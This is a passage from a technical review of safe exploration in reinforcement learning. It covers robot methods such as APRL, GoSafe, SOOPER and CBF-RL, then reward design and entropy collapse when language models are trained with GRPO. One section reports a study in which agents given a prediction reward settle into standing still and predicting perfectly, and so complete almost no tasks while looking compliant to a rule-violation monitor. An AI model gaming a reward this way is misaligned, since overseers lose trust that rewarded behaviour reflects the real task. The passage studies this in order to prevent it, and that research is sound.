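An older system kept every joint within a fixed range around a standing pose. The robot very quickly learned to walk, but its speed levelled off at 0.44 metres per second. The new system, APRL, starts with a narrow range and widens it slightly at every step. It also trains a model to predict the robot's next state, and it narrows the range by 10% whenever the prediction error exceeds a threshold. The robot therefore gets more freedom as its situation becomes familiar. It reached 0.62 metres per second, 41% faster, after the same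 training time, about 80 minutes. Without any limits, the robot moved too violently for the researchers to collect even a small amount of data.

The fixed range probably caused the plateau. In simulation, the same restriction held the robot to about 0.5 metres per second, and robots with the full range eventually did far better. But APRL also resets its neural networks from time to time so that they can keep learning, which the older system did not do, and this may explain part of the difference on the real robot.

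The APRL policy also walked faster than the restricted one on new terrain. It was twice as fast on a ramp and on grass, and almost four times as fast on a mattress. When Smith and colleagues froze one leg joint, the restricted policy did better at first, but APRL caught up with further training.

How a designer applies the limit also matters. In a simulated variant, the researchers subtracted a penalty for large movements from the reward, and the robot collected a high reward without walking forward. APRL instead applies its penalty when it updates the policy. APRL reduces falls but doesn't guarantee safety, which could be a serious problem for a larger robot.

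### A better controller on the far side of an unsafe gap

In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) worked with a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The task was to tune two controller settings without letting the pole drop. An existing algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and certifies neighbouring ones, much as the robot in the corridor certifies cells. It couldn't reach a second group of safe settings because unsafe ones lay in between. A more accurate value for the maximum slope wouldn't help, because the settings in the gap really are unsafe.

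GoSafe can reach a second, separate group of safe settings by intervening during a trial. In the experiment, it spent 20 trials on the same search as SafeOpt, then 100 trials learning the positions and speeds from which a known controller could keep the pole from falling. It then tried settings that might be unsafe, and switched to a safe controller whenever the pendulum neared the edge of these recoverable states. Most of these trials ended early, but GoSafe eventually found the second group, which contained a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell.

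A less cautious method found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Failures did little harm to this pendulum, so the cautious method used many more trials for a small improvement, but the same failures could have ended the experiment on a fragile machine.

### SOOPER: a safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly. This *prior policy* can come from a simulator or old data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, falls back on it while learning a better policy. Some of the same researchers developed ActSafe, which also seeks uncertain outcomes under a cautious estimate of cost.

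SOOPER learns a model of the machine from an ensemble of neural networks, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ × Q < d,

where d is the cost limit for the episode, t is the number of steps so far and γ is the discount factor. Q is the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, plus a charge for the model's uncertainty along the way. If the total reaches d, the prior policy acts instead.

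Suppose the cost limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, and the model predicts a further cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, an uncertainty penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the robot may take the action. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the robot switches to the prior policy. As with ActSafe, new data can later reduce the penalty enough to allow the action.

The learner trains its policy inside the model. Each imagined run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. The learner therefore gains from avoiding a takeover only where it can do better than the prior. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, it might never collect the data needed to prove that better policies are safe.

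Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. ActSafe guaranteed performance only for the final policy, so it could perform poorly throughout exploration. The proofs make much the same assumptions as those for ActSafe, including that the prior policy is safe.

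The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER then learned on the car itself. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. Over five training runs, the final policy earned roughly twice the prior's reward, and the researchers reported no violations of the cost limit. The car may still have touched a tyre, because the limit applies to total cost and a gentle touch adds little to it.

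In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new prior policy only on 25,000 steps recorded on the car, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the prior in five runs and stayed within the limit. However, the simulator-trained policy drove the car during the recording, so this test still depended indirectly on a simulator.

The researchers tested the separate parts of SOOPER only in simulation. When the bonus for uncertainty was too small, the learner failed to enlarge its safe region, and when it was too large, exploration reduced short-term reward. In another test, a fallback that only braked kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a prior policy that could already do a similar task, which suggests that a good fallback can help the learner explore as well as protect it.

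Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also paired a learner with a fallback in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. A recovery policy took control of a four-legged robot when the learner violated a safety condition, and returned control once it predicted no further violations. On the real robot, their method improved energy efficiency by 34% and doubled the time the robot could jump on two legs, so the interventions didn't prevent learning.

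### CBF-RL: filtering during training

A humanoid robot may lack the computing power to run a safety filter while it walks, or its sensors may be too noisy for one. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore used a filter during simulated training and removed it before putting the policy on the robot.

Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter lets h fall no faster than αh, where α is a constant. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to half a metre per second when it is half a metre away. It therefore slows down as it approaches and never hits the wall. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest permitted velocity.

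Adding such a filter only after training can make a robot over-cautious. Suppose a policy has learned to drive straight to a goal, and a pillar now stands in the way. The filter slows the robot until it stops in front of the pillar. The robot is safe but never reaches the goal, because the policy hasn't learned to go around the pillar.

In CBF-RL, the filter corrects unsafe actions during training, and the policy loses reward in proportion to how far its proposed action broke the rule. It loses up to one more point depending on how much the proposed action differs from the corrected one. The navigation test multiplies both penalties by 100. With that weighting, if the robot in the example proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, it would move at 2 metres per second and lose about 198 points. The policy can thus learn to propose safe actions itself.

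The navigation test was a simulation in which a disc-shaped robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with filter kept on | Success with filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

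The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it and did worse without it than a policy trained with no protection. Most of the success without a filter seems to come from the penalty. The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training, although the policy trained with both also coped better with random disturbances, at 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone. The comparison doesn't include a policy given a filter only after training, so it doesn't measure the over-caution that motivated the method.

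The physical robot was a Unitree G1 humanoid. The researchers trained its policy entirely in simulation, in 4,096 parallel environments, then ran it on the robot without further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, sensing them only through its own joints and movements. When it ran a policy trained without the barrier function, it caught its feet on the same steps and stumbled. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the physical tests. The tests show that safe behaviour learned in simulation can carry over to a real robot, but not that the robot could explore safely while learning.

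### Does a penalty for drops make a robot hand timid?

OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand system, in simulation and then ran it on a physical hand. It learned to turn a block in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The policy has a memory, so it can adapt to a particular hand and cube during an attempt even though its training has finished.

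In the essay *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the writer Gwern observed that Dactyl doesn't seem to test how its hand and cube behave, for example by stretching or shaking. He hypothesizes that the heavy penalty for dropping the cube keeps Dactyl from learning such movements.

The rewards fit this explanation. The hand earned 5 points for each goal it completed and lost 20 for a drop, which also ended the episode. An episode could contain 50 goals, so a drop at the start could also mean missing out on 250 points. Even without the 20-point penalty, there would still be a strong reason to hold on tightly.

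Other evidence suggests that the penalty is only part of the explanation. Akkaya and colleagues found that the hand learned a good deal through ordinary handling. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged 4 seconds. They also trained a separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger than average, and its accuracy soon rose from near chance to over 80%. Most of this information arrived within five seconds, so the hand may have had little need for special exploratory movements. The block-turning policy had the same 20-point penalty for drops, yet it tossed its block around. The researchers suggest that the hand handled the Rubik's cube more deliberately to avoid misaligning its faces.

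A penalty can hinder learning in this kind of task. In simulated training for another robot hand, *Visual Dexterity* (2022) reports that learning slowed as the penalty for using energy increased, and began to fail when the penalty was too large. That penalty discouraged movement in general, so the result doesn't establish how a penalty for drops affects learning.

Gwern proposes starting each training episode with *free play*, during which all rewards and penalties are zero. He knew of nobody who had tried it. Free play wouldn't remove the disadvantage of dropping the cube unless the simulator put it back in the hand afterwards. Comparing hands trained with and without free play, or with different penalties for drops, would test his hypothesis directly.

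### How far the hardware evidence goes

Only some of these machines learned while a mistake could damage them, and people had already supplied much of what kept them safe.

| Machine | Where the policy learned | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 quadruped | On the robot | A standing pose and rules for widening the joint range |
| Furuta pendulum | On the pendulum | Safe starting settings |
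| Race car | In a simulator or from recorded data, then on the car | A safe prior policy and a cost limit |
| G1 humanoid | In simulation | Barrier functions for obstacles and stairs |
| Dactyl hand | In simulation | A simulator with varied physical properties |

The machines that learned through physical trials were small, and each had one main task in a controlled setting. There were also few runs. The race car kept to the cost limit in all five training runs, but at 95% confidence, that result is compatible with as many as 45% of runs breaking the limit.

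Experiments are probably also more likely to be published when the prior turned out to be safe and the robot improved. Smith and colleagues mention their failed attempt without joint limits in one sentence. A team whose robot stays safe but learns nothing has little to publish, although such runs would help show how much caution stops a robot from learning. The quadruped and pendulum experiments each compared one strict limit with a more flexible method, so they show that a limit can stop learning on a real machine, but not how strict it must be to do so.

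## Training runs of language models

Language models are easier to experiment on than robots. Researchers can train a small one dozens of times and change one setting in each run, because a failed attempt uses up only computing time. These experiments show that even a tiny reward for predictable situations can stop a model from learning, and that ordinary training can narrow its behaviour without such a reward.

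### How a language model learns by trial and error

A language model writes text one token at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. If the model acts as an agent, the state also includes its latest observation, such as the description of a room.

For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and a program scores them. The most common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each answer an *advantage*, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has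 −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive advantages more likely and those in answers with negative advantages less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### A reward for predicting the next observation

In long tasks, it is common for every attempt in a group to fail, so designers look for rewards that the agent can earn along the way. One idea is to reward the agent for predicting what it will observe next. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this idea in 74 training runs.

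The main test was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agent has 50 steps to complete a task and earns 10 points for success and nothing for failure. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 150 training steps. Each training step usually included four attempts at each of eight tasks.

At each step, the agent also predicts its location, whether it will see any objects, and the state of any container. A program compares the prediction with the next observation and gives it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The agent then receives

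0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

so it earns points when its predictions improve and loses them when they get worse. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0 give rewards of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.04. These add up to 0.06, which is 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first.

The total reward for prediction can never exceed 0.1, however long the episode, while success is worth 10. An agent that stands still and predicts perfectly earns nothing more after its score reaches 1. The dark room problem therefore shouldn't arise, because the policy with the highest total reward still completes the task whenever it can.

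All eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that kept the prediction reward under standard GRPO collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps of an episode and completing almost no tasks. The 1.7-billion-parameter model first scored zero at training step 30, the 8-billion model at step 65 and the 4-billion model at step 85. The two larger models improved at first, but neither exceeded the success rate that the same model reached without the reward.

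Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 12 with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, versus 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, versus 21%. Its state entropy was 0.09, versus 0.91. But it attempted invalid actions only 0.5% of the time, versus 17.3%, so a designer who monitored only rule violations would have preferred it.

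### Dividing by the spread removes the safeguard

The collapse came from the way GRPO calculates advantages. When all four attempts at a task fail, they get the same task reward, so their total rewards differ only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce large advantages.

Suppose four steps in a failed group have prediction rewards of 0.05, −0.03, 0.04 and −0.06. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is 0.046, so the advantages are 1.08, −0.65, 0.86 and −1.29. If the designer makes the prediction reward ten times weaker, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold and the advantages stay the same. In symbols, with s for the change in prediction score and λ for the weight of the reward,

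(λs − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s − s̄) / σ,

where s̄ is the average of s and σ its standard deviation. The weight cancels out as long as the prediction reward accounts for most of the differences. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed.

An action that leads somewhere unexpected lowers the prediction score, so training discourages it. The agent then explores less and succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails and only the prediction score matters. The share of such groups rose to 100% and stayed there in the two runs where Wang recorded it throughout.

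Wang changed individual parts of the setup. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 tasks after training.

| Training setup | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |
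| Prediction reward, groups with no success left out | 40.7% |

The second and third rows differ in only one setting, and changing it prevented the collapse, so the comparison identifies the cause well. Even then, the agent did about as well without the prediction reward. Most rows come from a single run, but the collapse also occurred in a second run with different random numbers.

Results with other training algorithms support the same explanation. With the prediction reward, training collapsed under a variant of GRPO that still divides by the spread within a group, but not under three algorithms that don't. Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied equally widely. In checks during training, the success rate was 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward, but the agent never got stuck at zero. Large, meaningless advantages are therefore enough to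 slow learning, but in this test a complete collapse also required a reward the agent could control.

The result also held in WebShop, a simulated online store. In a small version of the store, the agent completed about 60% of tasks without the prediction reward and almost none with it. In the full version, the agent with the prediction reward kept up with the ordinary agent for about 60 training steps, and then its performance collapsed. In a third environment, a small model failed nearly every task even without the prediction reward, so the reward could not lower its performance much.

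### Wang's predictions, an escape and a false alarm

Before the runs finished, Wang published a cryptographic fingerprint of each prediction so that any later change could be detected. Several predictions were correct, including that the agent would not collapse without the division and that the weight of the reward wouldn't matter. Wang also expected smaller models to collapse sooner, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before the 4-billion one. Larger groups didn't reliably delay the collapse either. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts first reached zero success at steps 85, 135 and 80, respectively.

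One schedule with standard GRPO avoided collapse. Wang gradually reduced the weight of the prediction reward to zero, finishing while the agent was still in its early period of improvement. In checks near the end of training, that agent completed 40.1% of tasks. A slower reduction failed because the agent began to decline when the weight was still 0.068, and it didn't recover during roughly 30 final steps in which the weight was almost zero. Removing the division after an agent had already collapsed didn't help either. The agent's success rate stayed at zero for another 50 training steps because it had no successes to reinforce.

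Wang proposed as a general rule that an extra reward under GRPO is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it accounts for most of the advantage. The rule fits all the collapses under an extra reward, but it wrongly flags a reward for accurate recall. Recall accuracy rose slowly from 0.65 to 0.95, so the reward kept varying, yet the agent finished at 44.3%, level with the 44.1% average of three runs without any extra reward. Wang doesn't know why this reward didn't cause collapse, but suggests that collapse may require some useless behaviour that earns the agent the reward without any downside.

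Wang also trained the model to reproduce the predictions as text, instead of using them as a reward. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average success rose from 44.1% to 59.5% over three runs. But training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well on average, so the gain probably didn't come from a better understanding of the environment. Training could still collapse without the reward calculation. With the 8-billion-parameter model, success fell to zero in two of three runs on the correct predictions and reached 85% in the third.

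### How rewarding success narrows a policy

A policy can also narrow when the only reward is for correct answers. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Answer A is partly correct and earns 0.6 points, B earns nothing and C earns 1. The model initially gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and samples four answers at a time.

The first group has a 66% chance of containing no C. Suppose it contains two As and two Bs. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are then both 0.3, so each A has an advantage of 1 and each B has an advantage of −1. Suppose the update multiplies A's probability by 1.65 and B's by 0.61, leaves C's alone, and then rescales them to add up to 100%. C's share falls to 8.6%, although the group provided no evidence against it. The table shows three such updates, assuming each group contains two As and two Bs.

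| Updates | A | B | C | Policy entropy | Chance that the next group has no C | Chance that the next group is all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.36 bits | 66% | 6% |
| 1 | 71% | 21% | 8.6% | 1.13 bits | 70% | 25% |
| 2 | 85% | 9% | 6.2% | 0.77 bits | 77% | 51% |
| 3 | 92% | 4% | 4.1% | 0.47 bits | 85% | 72% |

Each update makes the model less likely to try C, the best answer. When a group consists only of As, all its advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Unlike the robot in the hot stove example, which abandoned a good route after bad luck, this model becomes less likely to choose C without ever having tried it.

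If the model samples C, the process can reverse. In a group of three As and one C, C has an advantage of 1.73 and each A has an advantage of −0.58. Whether the model collapses therefore depends on whether it finds the better answer before it stops exploring.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, estimated how each token's update changes policy entropy. To a first approximation, reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Discouraging either kind has the opposite effect. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. Policy entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

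*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fall in entropy with the same model and different training data, from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like going from about 2.6 equally likely next tokens to 1.03. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent, the first of which fell in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. These are single runs with different tasks and prompts, so the rates of decline are hard to compare. They show that entropy falls under ordinary training, but not how much better the models could have become if it hadn't.

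### Keeping entropy up

To prevent entropy collapse, Verma gave the policy a bonus for staying varied in the second and third versions of the search agent. When the bonus was too small, entropy still collapsed, and when it was too large, the agent produced incoherent text. Verma found no fixed bonus that worked throughout training, because the pressure towards collapse changes as the agent learns.

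The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which raises the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. GRPO commonly limits the relative change to 20%, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clip-Higher often raises the upper limit to 28%, so rare tokens can gain more probability in each update. Entropy stayed up for longer in Verma's run, but it eventually collapsed again. Verma warns that in a short test, such a delay could be mistaken for a solution.

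Xu and colleagues proposed balancing the updates instead. They add up the expected increases in entropy, I, and the expected decreases, D, in each batch, and calculate

λ = (D − I) / (D + I).

They then multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and I is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5.

They compared this method with others on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the share of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit only the token updates that narrow the policy most.

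| Method | Average accuracy | AIME problems solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| Balanced updates, one per batch | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Balancing kept entropy stable and gave the best results, but most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from making one larger update per batch. That change raised accuracy by 4.6 points even though entropy still collapsed, and balancing added another 2.3. Entropy collapse therefore doesn't determine how well a model performs.

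The entropy bonus caused the opposite problem. Entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and although the model's answers were more varied, it solved fewer AIME problems with 32 attempts at each than it did under ordinary GRPO.

The comparison is controlled, but the gain from balancing is less certain than it looks in the table. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each model by its score on the same tests, which tends to inflate all the results. During training, λ averaged only about 0.001, so most corrections were tiny. When they fixed λ at 0.001, accuracy was 49.8%, slightly below the result without balancing. The gain may depend on adjusting λ at the right moments, or it may be partly chance. Verma saw a similar problem in evaluations with about 36 questions, which had a margin of error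 of 16 percentage points. With 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points.

Another approach is to protect entropy only where the choice of token is likely to matter. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to positions where the model has several plausible next tokens and the top two are close. It adds a small entropy bonus at these positions, and a penalty if the average entropy there falls below a set fraction of its level early in training. With the same training budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.7% on five mathematics tests when trained with PAEC and 30.3% with GRPO. The gain was larger when only the most common of several answers was scored, at 41.6% compared with 35.5%.

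Bi and colleagues added information from outside the policy. They gave the model failed solutions from a stronger model, asked it to find and correct the errors, and gradually withdrew this help. Entropy at step 250 was about 0.15, five times as high as under GRPO, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 37.0% to 42.4%. The higher entropy may have helped, but the model also had better material to learn from, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

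After their search agent's entropy collapsed, Tai and colleagues returned to the checkpoint at step 20, raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Five steps later, the agent answered 42.3% of the questions in a web research test, more than the original run achieved when it continued unchanged. Collecting the data for one step took an average of about 25 minutes in this part of training, so training a collapsed agent further would have taken a lot of time. This was a single run, unlike the comparisons by Xu and Yang.

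### Does a KL penalty preserve exploration or restrict it?

A KL penalty can do either, depending on its weight β. In the example with three answers, suppose the reference policy is the model before training. We can then find the best policy for each of two values of β by reweighting the reference policy by exp(reward/β), as before.

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.40 |
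| Best policy with β = 1 | 58% | 25% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Best policy with β = 0.1 | 8% | 0.02% | 92% | 0.97 |

The penalty counteracts the loss of C by pushing A's probability back down when A becomes much more likely than in the reference policy. But a strong penalty also preserves bad behavior. With β at 1, the model still chooses the worthless answer B a quarter of the time. The table's figures are also for the best policy, which training may not find if the model rarely samples C.

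The experiments give some support to both effects. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to selected tokens, measured against the policy that generated the current batch rather than the original model. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it scored 5 points higher than ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. This suggests that a targeted penalty can help, but it is weak evidence about a penalty on every token.

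Bi and colleagues found signs that too much drift can be harmful. When they guided the model with correct solutions instead of failed ones, its KL divergence rose sharply between steps 70 and 130, and its performance collapsed. They call the link causal, but they didn't test whether limiting the divergence would have prevented the collapse.

The study also shows that a KL constraint can limit learning. The untrained model averaged 19.0% on the mathematics tests. Training it to imitate correct solutions raised this to 36.4% without a KL constraint but only to 26.8% with one, so the constraint removed more than half of the improvement. The model was imitating examples rather than exploring, so the result does not show that the constraint limited the search for new answers.

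A weak penalty may also fail to preserve exploration. The collapsed agents in Wang's main experiments all had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. Their policy entropy rose again after the collapse, and it recovered more in models whose reference policies had higher entropy. Wang thinks the KL penalty may have pulled the agents back towards their reference policies. Their choice of words became more varied, but they still completed no tasks. This fits the finding by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues that an agent can settle into a simple pattern with little further increase in KL divergence.

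None of these experiments varied only the weight of an ordinary KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so they can't show at what weight the penalty stops protecting exploration and starts preventing it. Tai and colleagues' results hint that an agent can explore while staying close to its reference. After the rollback, their agent drifted from its reference more slowly while its test results improved, though the lower learning rate may explain the slower drift.

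### How far the results apply to robots

The cancellation that Wang identified comes from the arithmetic, so it would also affect a robot whose training algorithm divides by the spread within each group. A small reward for predictable movements could dominate whenever every attempt at a task failed. Many robots learn with algorithms that use a separate network to estimate future reward, and training with one such algorithm, PPO, didn't collapse in Wang's test. The risk for those robots is probably lower, but the test was a single run with a language model.

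The narrowing in the three-answer example doesn't depend on language either. A robot that reinforces its successful movements will try the alternatives less often, as A2C did in some of the gridworld runs. Physical surroundings may slow this narrowing, because friction, sensor noise and changing loads can take a robot into new states even when its policy always chooses the same action. They may also make the remedies dangerous, since an entropy bonus that produces incoherent text in a language model could make a robot arm move violently. Rolling back the policy would restore its earlier behaviour but would not repair physical damage such as a broken gearbox.
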